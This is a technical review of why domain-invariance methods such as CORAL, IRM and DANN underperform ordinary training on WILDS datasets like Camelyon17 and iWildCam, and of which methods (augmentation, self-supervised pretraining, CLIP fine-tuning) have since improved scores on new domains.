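When Gao and colleagues ran invariance methods on iWildCam themselves, the models' scores dropped less on new cameras than those of ERM models that scored the same on familiar cameras. Most still scored below ERM on the new cameras. The methods would produce this pattern if they discarded useful features along with harmful ones, but also if they simply trained worse models.

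### The cost of matching features when label frequencies differ

Label shift gives a more exact version of the argument. Suppose impala make up a share $\pi_1 = 0.9$ of the photos at one camera and $\pi_2 = 0.1$ at another. If the features have the same distribution at both cameras, any classifier that uses them will answer "impala" for the same share $q$ of photos at each. At a camera where the true share is $\pi$, at least $|\pi - q|$ of the answers must be wrong, because the number of "impala" answers differs from the number of impala by that much. The two error rates therefore satisfy

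$$\text{error}_1 + \text{error}_2 \;\ge\; |\pi_1 - q| + |q - \pi_2| \;\ge\; |\pi_1 - \pi_2| = 0.8$$

The average error is at least 40%, even if the original photos are easy to classify. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proved the general result for classifiers that must give positive answers equally often in two social groups.

A similar bound holds for PovertyMap, where the label is a number. If the predictions have the same average in two countries whose true averages differ by $\Delta$, the two mean squared errors sum to at least $\Delta^2/2$. Average wealth ranges from −0.4 to +0.8 across countries, so the sum is at least $1.2^2/2 = 0.72$ for the poorest and richest countries.

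In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019), Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues looked for this effect in practice. They trained DANN to transfer between three collections of digit images that differ in how often each digit occurs. In each of four transfers, accuracy on the unlabelled target rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the labelled source kept rising. They attribute the decline to the mismatch in digit frequencies. Overfitting to the source could produce the same curves, and a run with matched frequencies would help separate the two causes.

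*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) goes further and calls methods that align features and minimize source error "fundamentally flawed when label distributions differ between source and target domains". This is too strong for CORAL on WILDS, because the bound weakens as soon as the match is imperfect. If the shares of "impala" answers at the two cameras can differ by $t$, the same argument gives a bound of only $0.8 - t$, which is no constraint once $t$ reaches 0.8.

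CORAL can leave that much room even when its penalty is zero, since it matches only means and covariances. Here is an invented feature that shows this:

| Camera | Value for impala | Value for everything else | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% impala | 1/3 | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% impala | 3 | −1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The rule "impala if the value is positive" makes no errors at either camera, and CORAL's penalty is zero. DANN would penalize this feature, because a domain classifier can identify the camera from a single value. The bound is therefore a bigger problem for DANN than for CORAL. On Camelyon17, FMoW and PovertyMap, Koh and colleagues also used the smallest CORAL weight they had tried, which limited how closely the features had to match.

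### Losses without label shift

Label shift can't be the only problem, because CORAL scored lower than ERM on two datasets that have almost no label shift between domains. The gap was 10.8 points on Camelyon17, where half of the patches from every hospital contain tumour, and 1.5 points on RxRx1, where every experimental batch contains nearly the same list of treatments, most of them once.

Alignment can fail even when the labels are balanced. Zhao and colleagues show this with a single input $x$ that runs from −1 to 0 in the source and from 1 to 2 in the target. The label is 1 for the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target, so the rule "1 if $x$ is between −½ and 1½" is always right. Shifting the source up by 1 and the target down by 1 makes the two distributions match exactly, but every value then has opposite labels in the two domains, so the error rates of any classifier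 sum to 1. Training with labels from the source only would not reveal the problem. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) likewise describes the error from information lost in alignment as unobservable. It also gives examples where ERM on the source alone does better than alignment.

This could have happened to the alignment methods that Sagawa and colleagues ran with unlabelled patches from the Camelyon17 test hospital. It explains the original comparison poorly, since all three training hospitals had labels. If CORAL had discarded information about tumours, it should have been less accurate at the training hospitals. Instead it averaged 95.4% there, compared with 93.2% for ERM, so whatever it lost mattered only at the test hospital.

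Stain colour may also predict the label within a hospital. CORAL's penalty compares hospitals, so it can miss this completely. Gao and colleagues report that stain correlates with the label in the training set, although the labels are balanced within each hospital. The way Koh and colleagues sampled the patches could produce such a correlation, because slides with large tumours contribute many of the tumour patches, while the normal patches are a random sample from the hospital. If most of a hospital's tumour patches come from two or three of its ten slides, the colour of those slides predicts the tumour label. Slides would then be better domains than hospitals, but the comparison of methods did not include a run with slides as domains.

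In RxRx1, CORAL had to match cells of different types. Of the 33 training batches, 16 contain one human cell type, 7 a second, 7 a third and 3 a fourth. Two batches picked at random have different cell types 69% of the time, and the types look different under the microscope. Each treatment occurs in every cell type, so the cell type alone does not predict the treatment. It would therefore count as spurious under the four-part scheme of Gao and colleagues. Yet a model may need the cell type to interpret the rest of the image, because the same treatment can look different in different cells. The scheme leaves out features like this, which help only in combination with others.

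Batch effects can also resemble the signal. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a more concentrated growth medium makes cells multiply, and so does a treatment that activates growth genes. A penalty that removes the first effect will tend to remove the second. CORAL's scores fit this explanation, since it was less accurate than ERM on familiar batches (34.0% against 35.9%) as well as on new ones.

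### Too few domains to expose a spurious feature

With only three hospitals, a meaningless property can easily match a useful one by chance. In Camelyon17, one training hospital has more late-stage patients than the other two. If a hospital's incidental properties, such as whether its scanner makes bright or dark images, were set by independent coin flips, a given property would have a 2 in 8 chance of separating this hospital from the other two. About five out of 20 such properties would then match the difference in cancer stage perfectly. With 243 cameras, a perfect match would almost never happen.

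Gao and colleagues study this effect in a linear model. Each domain $d$ has $p_{\text{dom}}$ attributes, of which $p_{\text{robust}}$ affect the label and the rest are spurious. All of them are independent random draws:

$$\mu^{(d)}_{\text{robust}} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tau^2 I), \qquad \mu^{(d)}_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tau^2 I)$$

$$y = \beta_{\text{obj}}^\top x_{\text{obj}} + \beta_{\text{robust}}^\top \mu^{(d)}_{\text{robust}} + \text{noise}$$

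The learner observes only features that scatter around the attributes with variance $\sigma^2$. The ratio $\gamma^2 = \tau^2/\sigma^2$ measures how much domains differ compared with the variation inside each one, and Gao and colleagues consider the case where it is above 1. Across all possible domains, the spurious attributes have no relation to the label, but in a sample of $D$ domains they correlate with it by chance. Collecting more photos from the same $D$ cameras does not weaken that correlation.

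The theorems assume unlimited data from each domain and concern the excess error, meaning the squared error in new domains beyond that of the best possible linear model. It is convenient to measure it in units of

$$C = \frac{\tau^2\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}\,\lVert\beta_{\text{robust}}\rVert^2$$

Theorem 1 is about ordinary training. If there are fewer domains than attributes, the expected excess error is at least

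$$C\left(1 - \frac{D}{p_{\text{dom}}}\right)$$

Theorem 2 is about targeted augmentation, which randomizes the spurious features in the training data and leaves the robust ones alone. For any $r$ between 0 and 1, and for $D > 2(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\log(4Dp_{\text{robust}})/(1-r)^2$, the expected excess error is at most

$$C\left(\frac{1}{D} + \frac{2(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\log(4Dp_{\text{robust}})}{D(1+\gamma^2 r)^2}\right)$$

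Theorem 3 combines the two. If $p_{\text{robust}}$ is small enough relative to $p_{\text{dom}}$, targeted augmentation has the lower expected error whenever

$$\frac{4\gamma^4}{(\gamma^2-1)^2}(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\log(2p_{\text{dom}}) \;<\; D \;<\; p_{\text{dom}} - 4(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\log(2p_{\text{dom}})$$

Gao and colleagues' simulations show what the theorems imply with as many domains as Camelyon17 and iWildCam have. They use 5 robust attributes, 500 spurious ones and $\gamma^2 = 10$, values that are not estimates for any WILDS dataset.

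| Training domains | ERM, excess error at least | Targeted augmentation, excess error at most | Does Theorem 3 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, as in Camelyon17 | 0.99 C | no bound | no |
| 243, as in iWildCam | 0.52 C | 0.035 C | yes, from 240 to 311 domains |

With three hospitals, ERM gets almost no help from having several domains. Targeted augmentation has no guarantee there either, because Theorem 2 requires at least 15 domains, even with a single robust attribute and $D = 3$ substituted into the right-hand side of its condition. Randomizing stain colour worked very well on Camelyon17 despite the missing guarantee.

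The theory is least favourable to full invariance. Theorem 4 states that a model trained with all domain-dependent features randomized has an excess error of exactly $C$, however many domains there are. ERM can't do worse than that in this model. The proofs imply that its excess error along any direction in the space of attributes is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\tau^2 - \lambda}{\lambda + \sigma^2}\right)^2$$

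where $\lambda$ is how much the training domains vary in that direction. When $\gamma^2 > 1$, this is largest at $\lambda = 0$, where it equals the error from ignoring the direction altogether. So the accidental correlations that ERM learns never cost more than discarding the habitat would. This depends on having plenty of data. In simulations with 5,000 examples in total, full invariance did beat ERM when there were few domains.

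### How many domains IRM needs

The results of Gao and colleagues are averages over randomly drawn domains, whereas IRM is meant to protect against the worst case. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) calculates how many domains IRM needs to provide that protection. In its model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, while $d_e$ "environmental" features have a relation to the label that changes from domain to domain.

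IRM can fail to exclude environmental features when they are combined. Suppose one colour measurement is higher in tumour tissue at hospital A but unrelated to tumours at hospital B, and another is higher in tumour tissue only at B. Neither has a stable relation to the label, but their sum predicts tumours equally well at both hospitals, with the same best weight. IRM therefore accepts the sum, which would mislead the model at a hospital where the relations reverse. Adding a third training hospital where both measurements are higher in tumour tissue would prevent this, because the sum predicts tumours more strongly there than at A or B. No other combination of the two works at all three hospitals either.

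Rosenfeld and colleagues prove the general rule for linear models with unlimited data. The best solution to the IRM problem ignores the environmental features if and only if there are more training domains than environmental features ($d_e$). Otherwise, some solution satisfies IRM's constraint, uses environmental features and has a lower training error than the truly invariant model. The three hospitals in Camelyon17 would be enough for at most two environmental features, and images surely have many more. This condition is milder than the sufficient condition that Arjovsky and colleagues gave. With 10 invariant and 90 environmental features, it requires 91 domains instead of just over 100.

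More domains may not be enough for non-linear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that ignores the environmental features on inputs near the training data and uses them on all other inputs. With 100 environmental features, one version differs from the invariant model on at most about four in a million training examples, or about one patch in a training set the size of Camelyon17's. This difference barely changes IRM's penalty, yet in a sufficiently different domain the model gives the same answers as ERM on nearly every example. The construction proves that such models exist but doesn't show that training finds them.

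Too few domains can explain why IRM failed to beat ERM, but not why it did worse. The theory predicts that IRM falls back to something like ERM's solution. That fits the near-ties on PovertyMap and, less closely, FMoW, but not IRM's much lower score on iWildCam or CORAL's lower score on Camelyon17.

The number of domains also predicts the results poorly across datasets. The methods gained nothing on Amazon, which has 1,252 training reviewers, and IRM did far worse on iWildCam, with 243 cameras, than on FMoW, with 11 years. Having many domains may not be enough, because they must also differ in the right ways. Arjovsky and colleagues note that two random subsets of one dataset provide no diversity. Satellite images change gradually, so 11 consecutive years may provide less diversity than 11 distinct domains.

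### Small batches and small domains

Domains also have to be large enough to compare. CORAL and IRM sample every camera equally often, even those with few photos, and by default compare groups of eight examples.

If a pass over iWildCam draws as many photos as the training set contains, each camera supplies about $129{,}809 / 243 \approx 534$ of them. The pass then draws each photo from a 10-photo camera about 53 times, but covers at most 6% of the largest camera's photos. This repetition makes a model more likely to memorize the repeated photos. But CORAL used the same sampling and did about as well as ERM, so the sampling alone did not cause IRM's collapse.

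Eight photos also give a noisy picture of a camera. Suppose that two cameras have exactly the same feature distribution, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The averages of eight independent photos from each still differ by chance, and the expected squared distance between them is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_2 \rVert^2 = \frac{2}{8}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$$

This is a quarter of the total variance of the features. CORAL therefore penalizes variance of every kind, including the differences between species that the classifier needs. The estimated covariances are even noisier, since the ResNet-50 used for iWildCam has 2,048 features and so about two million distinct entries in its covariance matrix. This noise doesn't depend on the size of the domain, so groups of eight would give equally noisy comparisons even in Camelyon17, which has around 100,000 training patches per hospital. Training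 with larger groups would show whether the noise contributed to CORAL's deficit there.

### A bias in IRM's penalty

IRM has a further problem in small domains. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) notes that IRM is defined using the loss over a domain's whole distribution, while the practical algorithm has only a finite training set. The algorithm estimates its penalty by multiplying derivatives from two halves of a batch, and this estimate is correct on average only if the halves are drawn independently. Koh and colleagues suspect that they are not independent on iWildCam, because the code samples without replacement from cameras with few photos.

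The size of the bias follows from a short calculation. Let $g_k$ be the derivative for photo $k$, and let $\bar g$ and $\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance of these derivatives over all $n$ photos from one camera. The penalty on the training data should be $\bar g^2$. When the code multiplies the two half-batch averages, every term in the product is $g_i g_j$ for two different photos, and all such pairs are equally likely. The expected value is therefore

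$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} g_i g_j \;=\; \frac{(n\bar g)^2 - \sum_k g_k^2}{n(n-1)} \;=\; \bar g^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{n-1}$$

The last step uses $\sum_k g_k^2 = n(\bar g^2 + \sigma^2)$. The estimate is too low by $\sigma^2/(n-1)$, whatever the batch size.

For example, suppose a camera has exactly eight photos, all of them in the batch. Four have a derivative of +1 and four have −1, so the correct penalty is zero. If one half of the photos averages +0.5, the other half must average −0.5, and their product is negative. The average product over all possible splits is −1/7. With a penalty weight of 1,000, the largest that Koh and colleagues tried, this subtracts about 143 from the training objective on average.

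Training can exploit this error by making the derivatives within a camera with few photos more spread out, which raises $\sigma^2$ and lowers the estimated penalty without making the model more invariant. For a model that has never trained on these photos, the product would still be an unbiased estimate of the squared derivative over the camera's whole distribution. The problem arises when training repeatedly reuses the same few photos. Drawing the two halves independently, with replacement, would remove the bias relative to the training photos.

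The bias shrinks quickly as the domain grows, from 14% of $\sigma^2$ for eight photos to 0.5% for the median camera's 194 photos and 0.01% for the largest camera. Results on other datasets only partly support the explanation. IRM also did very badly on OGB-MolPCBA, where the domains are similarly small. But it did just as badly on RxRx1, where a training batch has about 1,230 images and the bias is below 0.1% of $\sigma^2$. V-REx, which does not use this product, failed on RxRx1 too, so something other than the bias must have gone wrong there.

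One possible reason is random error in the penalty. With four examples in each half and a true derivative of zero, the product has a standard deviation of $\sigma^2/4$, which for the median camera is almost 50 times the bias. These errors cancel out over many batches, but they make each update less reliable, and a large penalty weight amplifies them. RxRx1 may be especially affected because its classes are 1,139 different treatments, so two groups of eight images rarely have a treatment in common. Any difference between the groups' losses or derivatives mostly reflects which treatments happened to be in the batch.

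The bias therefore remains a plausible cause of IRM's result on iWildCam, but nobody has shown that it was the cause. An easy, direct test would be to rerun IRM using sampling with replacement, or without the smallest cameras, and see whether macro F1 recovers from 15.1.

### Which explanation fits which dataset

No single explanation covers all the results, and for most datasets the experiment that would decide between them is missing.

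| Dataset | Loss of useful features | Too few domains | Too little data per domain | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | weak: balanced labels, and CORAL did well at the training hospitals | fits the lack of gains, but not CORAL's deficit | domains are large, but groups of eight are noisy | CORAL with larger groups, with slides as domains and on other hospital splits |
| iWildCam | partial: habitat is worth about 2 points, and label shift is strong | less likely with 243 cameras | plausible for IRM | IRM with replacement, or without small cameras |
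| FMoW | fits CORAL's equal drop on old and new images, though label shift over time is small | plausible: 11 similar years | unlikely: about 7,000 images per year on average | ERM with years sampled equally |
| PovertyMap | fits the runs with unlabelled images, which also did worse in training countries | plausible: 13 or 14 countries | unlikely: about 700 images per country | scores for each fold, and a check of which features alignment removed |
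| Amazon | possible if reviewers' typical ratings differ | unlikely with 1,252 reviewers | possible: about 200 reviews per reviewer | label shift between reviewers, and runs with larger groups |
| RxRx1 | fits: cell types differ, and batch effects resemble treatment effects | possible with 33 batches | noise is plausible, IRM's bias is not | penalties applied only between batches of the same cell type |

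## What has improved performance on new domains?

Since 2021, scores on new domains have risen by up to 27 points on Camelyon17, 15 on iWildCam and 9 on FMoW, but have hardly changed on PovertyMap and Amazon. The gains came from altering the training images, using unlabelled images from the new domain and starting from large pretrained networks. Most of these methods still ended with ordinary training (ERM), and few needed domain labels.

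### Random changes to the training images

The easiest improvement to make is data augmentation. Sagawa and colleagues used two generic forms, RandAugment and Cutout. RandAugment applies a few operations from a fixed list, such as rotating the image or changing its colours or contrast, and Cutout blanks out a random square.

| Dataset and metric | ERM without augmentation | ERM with augmentation |
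|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 70.8 (7.2) | 82.0 (7.4) |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 30.6 (1.1) | 32.2 (1.2) |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | 33.7 (1.5) | 34.8 (1.5) |
| PovertyMap, lower of urban and rural correlation | 0.50 (0.07) | 0.49 (0.06) |

Only the gain on Camelyon17 is clearly larger than the noise, at about 3.4 standard errors if there were ten runs as before. It probably comes from the random colour changes. Laboratories dye tissue with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. Randomly changing a patch's colours roughly imitates another laboratory's staining without altering the cells or the label. A network trained on the same tumour in many shades is less likely to rely on the shade, and the new hospital's shade is more likely to resemble one in the training data.

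PovertyMap has no such match. Its images have several spectral channels beyond visible light, for which researchers have developed few augmentations. Colour may also be part of the signal, since the greenness of fields can be correlated with wealth.

### Unlabelled images from the new domain

Two methods did better than augmentation alone by also training on unlabelled images. In Noisy Student, a teacher network trains on the labelled images and then predicts labels for the unlabelled ones. A student network trains on both sets, with strong augmentation, and becomes the teacher for the next round. SwAV first trains a network without labels to assign two altered versions of each image, such as two crops with different colours, to the same cluster. The network then trains on the labelled images.

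FixMatch, a third method, also trains a model on its own predicted labels, but it updates the labels in every batch from the start instead of using a fully trained teacher to produce them.

| Method | Camelyon17 | FMoW | iWildCam | PovertyMap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM with augmentation | 82.0 (7.4) | 34.8 (1.5) | 32.2 (1.2) | 0.49 (0.06) |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 (1.7) | 37.8 (0.6) | 32.1 (0.7) | 0.42 (0.11) |
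| SwAV | 91.4 (2.0) | 36.3 (1.0) | 29.0 (2.0) | 0.45 (0.05) |
| FixMatch | 71.0 (4.9) | 32.1 (2.0) | 31.0 (1.3) | 0.30 (0.11) |

On Camelyon17, SwAV beats ERM by almost four standard errors and Noisy Student beats it by about two. On FMoW, Noisy Student's lead over ERM is about three standard errors, but SwAV's 1.5-point lead could be noise. Both methods also made Camelyon17 results much more consistent between random seeds, which matters to a hospital that will use just one trained model.

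FixMatch lost 11 points on Camelyon17, although it had done very well on the older DomainNet benchmark. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that constantly changing the predicted labels hurts generalization. Many of those labels are wrong early in training, and the network then trains on them.

None of this required hospital or year labels during training, beyond knowing which images came from the new domain. Hospitals accumulate unlabelled slides anyway, so the requirement is realistic there. For iWildCam, the unlabelled photos came from cameras outside the test set, which may be one reason neither method helped. PovertyMap had unlabelled images from the test countries, so the same explanation doesn't apply. Predicted labels are awkward for a numerical target such as wealth, but SwAV's pretraining doesn't depend on the target, and it still scored below ERM. Results were no better on non-image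 data. On Amazon, further pretraining of the language model on unlabelled reviews gave 53.9%, against 54.2% for ERM.

In *Connect Later*, Qu and Xie (2024) offer an explanation for the contrast between Camelyon17 and iWildCam. They trained a classifier to separate two groups of images after random crops and colour changes, and used its error rate to measure how often images from the two groups are confused. Earlier theory predicts that pretraining like SwAV's carries over to new domains if images that differ in both class and domain are confused less often than images that differ in only one.

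| Images differ in | Camelyon17 | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|
| domain only | 0.160 | 0.116 |
| class only | 0.198 | 0.071 |
| both | 0.152 | 0.076 |

Camelyon17 meets the condition. iWildCam misses it by only 0.005, and each figure is an average over 15 pairs of groups. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later found the same order on iWildCam using RandAugment, again with a difference of 0.005. The explanation is plausible but rests on very small differences. Qu and Xie also used an iWildCam network that had been pretrained with SwAV on ImageNet photos, so its score of 31.2 is little evidence of how well pretraining on camera-trap photos works. The 29.0 in the table above is more relevant.

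### Varying only what should not matter

Generic augmentation helped on Camelyon17 because one of the standard transformations happened to resemble the real difference between hospitals. Gao and colleagues instead designed targeted augmentations for each dataset. These vary the stain in Camelyon17 and the scenery, but not the habitat, in iWildCam.

For Camelyon17 they used Stain Color Jitter, which Tellez and colleagues had published in 2018. Dyes absorb light, and the fraction of light that gets through falls exponentially with the amount of dye. Taking logarithms therefore turns a pixel's colour $x$ into amounts of dye, $S$. The method changes these amounts at random and converts the result back to a colour. Leaving out a small constant that avoids the logarithm of zero, the steps are

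$$S = -\log(x)\,M^{-1}, \qquad x' = \exp\big(-(\alpha S + \beta)M\big)$$

The matrix $M$ shows how strongly each dye absorbs red, green and blue light. The random number $\alpha$ is close to 1, and $\beta$ is close to 0. With $\alpha = 1.2$ and $\beta = 0$, a pixel that let through half of the light now lets through $0.5^{1.2} \approx 0.44$ of it, as if the laboratory had used a fifth more dye, while every cell keeps its shape.

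Stain Color Jitter reached 90.5% accuracy at the test hospital. The best of the other methods that Gao and colleagues ran, which included generic augmentations, LISA, DANN, CORAL and IRM, reached 75.3%. The lead of 15.2 points shrinks to 8.5 when compared with the 82.0% that generic augmentation had reached in experiments by Sagawa and colleagues. Stain Color Jitter also comes within a point of SwAV without using any images from the test hospital.

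For iWildCam they used copy-paste, which has four steps:

1. Take a training photo of an animal and an outline of the animal, which existing detection software has already produced.
2. List the training cameras that have recorded the same species.
3. Pick a random empty photo from one of those cameras. The training set has 48,021 empty photos in all.
4. Paste the animal onto it and keep the species label.

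The second step preserves habitat. Macro F1 on new cameras rose to 36.5, compared with 33.3 for the best other method. The table compares this rule with looser and stricter ways of choosing backgrounds. The figures in brackets are standard errors.

| Backgrounds | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| the original ones | 46.5 (0.4) | 30.2 (0.3) |
| any training camera | 47.1 (1.1) | 34.7 (0.5) |
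| cameras that recorded the species | 50.2 (0.7) | 36.5 (0.4) |
| cameras in the same country | 49.3 (0.9) | 36.7 (0.7) |

Pasting onto any background removes the link between species and scenery, so it comes closest to full invariance. Its drop between familiar and new cameras is the smallest, at 12.4 points, but it scores lower on both than the species rule, which takes habitat into account. For the last row, Gao and colleagues worked out each camera's country from approximate coordinates, which they had for only about half of the locations. Using the country gave no measurable gain over the species rule, so the benchmark's camera and species labels were already a good enough guide to habitat.

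This is the clearest case in which domain labels helped. The camera label determines which backgrounds are suitable for an animal, and the network trains on the altered photos using ordinary ERM, with no penalty on differences between cameras' features.

The method needs knowledge that the labels don't contain. Someone had to recognize that the scenery is misleading but the habitat isn't, and separately trained detectors supplied the animal outlines. The method also can't help with a species that only one training camera recorded, because every pasted animal gets another background from that same camera.

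### Combining pretraining with targeted augmentation

Qu and Xie combined SwAV with targeted augmentation by pretraining a network with SwAV and then training it on labelled images with the targeted augmentations. They ran each method 20 times on Camelyon17 and 15 times on iWildCam, more than most WILDS studies. The figures in brackets are 95% margins of error.

| Method | Camelyon17 | iWildCam |
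|---|---|---|
| ERM | 65.2 (1.1) | 30.4 (0.6) |
| SwAV pretraining | 91.4 (0.9) | 31.2 (0.6) |
| Targeted augmentation | 90.5 (0.4) | 36.1 (0.7) |
| ICON | 93.8 (0.3) | 34.5 (1.4) |
| SwAV pretraining, then targeted augmentation | 94.9 (0.4) | 36.9 (0.7) |

On Camelyon17, the two methods together score more than three points higher than either one alone. On iWildCam, nearly all of the gain comes from the pasted backgrounds, and the 0.8 points that pretraining adds could be noise.

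ICON aims for a kind of invariance by training one classifier to fit both the labels in the training domains and the clusters that the unlabelled images form. It beat ERM by a wide margin on both datasets, while DANN and CORAL scored 64.5% and 62.3% on Camelyon17 in the same comparison. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the invariance from that of the clustering, which is similar to SwAV's.

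Targeted augmentation has an obvious cost, which is that each new dataset needs an expert. Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this with a single recipe for every dataset. They use a Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Each pattern has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The phases largely determine edges and shapes, while the amplitudes carry much of the overall colour and texture. Given a labelled image $x_1$ and an image $x_2$ from the target domain, the method keeps the phases of $x_1$ and mixes part of the amplitudes:

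$$A_{\text{new}} = (1-\lambda)\,A(x_1) + \lambda\,A(x_2)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a random number that sets how far the image moves towards the other image's style. The method also crossfades the two images pixel by pixel, then blends the result with the restyled image. As in *Connect Later*, these steps follow SwAV pretraining.

| Augmentation after pretraining | Camelyon17 | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|
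| none | 91.4 | 31.2 |
| crossfade only | 69.8 | 29.1 |
| amplitude mixing only | 95.3 | 34.2 |
| both | 96.3 | 36.3 |

Amplitude mixing accounts for most of the improvement on both datasets. A crossfade alone lowered performance on Camelyon17 by more than 20 points, probably because it lays one patient's cells over another's. If the second patch contains a tumour and the first does not, the label "normal" is no longer quite accurate for the combined image.

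Wang and colleagues state that their method outperforms augmentations designed for each dataset. It does on Camelyon17, where SwAV combined with stain jitter had reached 94.9%. On iWildCam, their method scored 36.3, slightly below the equivalent combination (36.9) and copy-paste without unlabelled images (36.5). That result is still useful because the method needs no animal outlines or knowledge of habitats, though its two mixing ratios need careful tuning.

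### Large pretrained networks

The highest iWildCam scores come from CLIP models, which OpenAI released in 2021. Each has one network for images and another for text, which were trained on image–caption pairs from the internet to produce similar features for an image and its caption. Researchers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller labelled dataset.

Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, fine-tune CLIP with the same objective that produced it. They turn each label into a sentence such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name. For a batch of $B$ images $I_i$ with sentences $T_i$, image features $f$ and text features $g$, half of the loss is

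$$-\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{\exp\big(f(I_i)\cdot g(T_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} \exp\big(f(I_i)\cdot g(T_j)\big)}$$

One half of the loss is small when each image matches its own sentence better than the other sentences in the batch. The other half is small when each sentence matches its own image better than the other images. The iWildCam record also involved averaging the parameters of the fine-tuned network with those of the original CLIP.

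*Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) proposes averaging the parameters of many networks fine-tuned with different settings, instead of keeping the best one and discarding the rest, as researchers usually do. The greedy version adds networks one at a time in order of validation accuracy, keeping each only if the average does not get worse on validation data. Networks fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to lie in one region of low error, so their average usually lies there too. The averaged network takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals.

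The table gives macro F1 on iWildCam. ViT-B and ViT-L are a smaller and a larger version of the transformer architecture that CLIP uses.

| Network and training | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original ERM result | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B, no fine-tuning | 8.7 | 11.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B, ordinary fine-tuning | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| ViT-L, ERM without CLIP's pretraining | 22.6 | 7.8 |
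| CLIP ViT-L, ordinary fine-tuning | 55.6 | 43.5 |
| ViT-L, soup of more than 70 networks | 57.6 | 43.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L, fine-tuning with copy-paste | 56.6 | 45.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L at higher resolution, fine-tuning with the original objective | 59.9 | 46.0 |

The pretraining matters far more than the architecture. When Qu and Xie trained the same large network without it, macro F1 on new cameras was 7.8. More elaborate fine-tuning methods add much less. The model soup beat its own ERM baseline by 1.9 points (43.3 against 41.4), but Gao and colleagues got 43.5 by fine-tuning single networks in the ordinary way. The top score also benefits from sharper images. On the smaller network, fine-tuning with CLIP's original objective gained 0.6 points over ordinary fine-tuning, which is within the margin of error. Averaging the fine-tuned network with the original CLIP raised the gain to 2.1 points.

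CLIP without fine-tuning scored slightly higher on the new cameras than on the familiar ones. It had not trained on labelled photos from either group, so this comparison is a rough check on whether photos from the new cameras are harder to classify. There is no sign that they are, but the scores are too low to be conclusive.

On FMoW, ordinary fine-tuning of the smaller CLIP network reached 39.2% accuracy in the worst region, and fine-tuning with CLIP's original training objective reached 41.3%. On Camelyon17, ordinary fine-tuning of the larger CLIP network reached 96.0%. Stain jitter raised that to 97.1%, and copy-paste added two points on iWildCam, so knowledge about the domains remained useful even with a strong pretrained network.

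None of these CLIP experiments used the domain labels in the loss, and Goyal and colleagues even chose their settings on in-distribution validation data. The experiments also didn't test an invariance penalty, so it is unknown from them whether one would improve a network of this kind. Vision models have improved a great deal since CLIP, so these scores are unlikely to be the limit.

### The remaining gaps

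For each dataset, the next table compares the highest score on new domains from this section with the most informative reference. For the FMoW and Amazon references, Sagawa and colleagues trained ERM on the "unlabelled" data with its true labels.

| Dataset | New domains | Reference | Reference score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 97.1 | same model, training hospitals | 99.4 | 2.3 |
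| iWildCam | 46.0 | same model, familiar cameras | 59.9 | 13.9 |
| FMoW | 41.3 | ERM with labels for images from the test years | 58.7 | 17.4 |
| PovertyMap | 0.50 | same model, training countries | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Amazon | 54.2 | ERM with labels for the test reviewers' other reviews | 56.4 | 2.2 |

Camelyon17 is close to solved, at least for this one test hospital. The gap has shrunk from 22.9 points to 2.3, and part of what remains may exist only because the held-out patches from the training hospitals overlap with training patches.

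On iWildCam, the score on new cameras rose by 15 points, but the gap shrank only from 16.0 to 13.9. The best models now do about as well at new locations as the original ones did at familiar locations, but they have improved at familiar locations too. Labelled photos from more cameras would probably narrow the gap further. With true labels for the photos from the extra cameras, the ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues scored 44.0, close to the CLIP results, with a gap of 10.6 points. That experiment also used seven times as many photos, so it is unclear whether the extra cameras or the extra photos mattered.

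FMoW has the most room for improvement. Labels for recent images raise ERM's score by 23.9 points, but CLIP improved on ERM by only 6.5. On PovertyMap, no method in this section beat ERM without augmentation.

Amazon's small gap, by contrast, suggests that a method that treats new reviewers as well as familiar ones would probably gain little. The extra labels there came from the test reviewers, so they were no longer new to the model, but the score still rose by only 2.2 points. For the reviewer at the 10th percentile, that is fewer than two additional reviews classified correctly.
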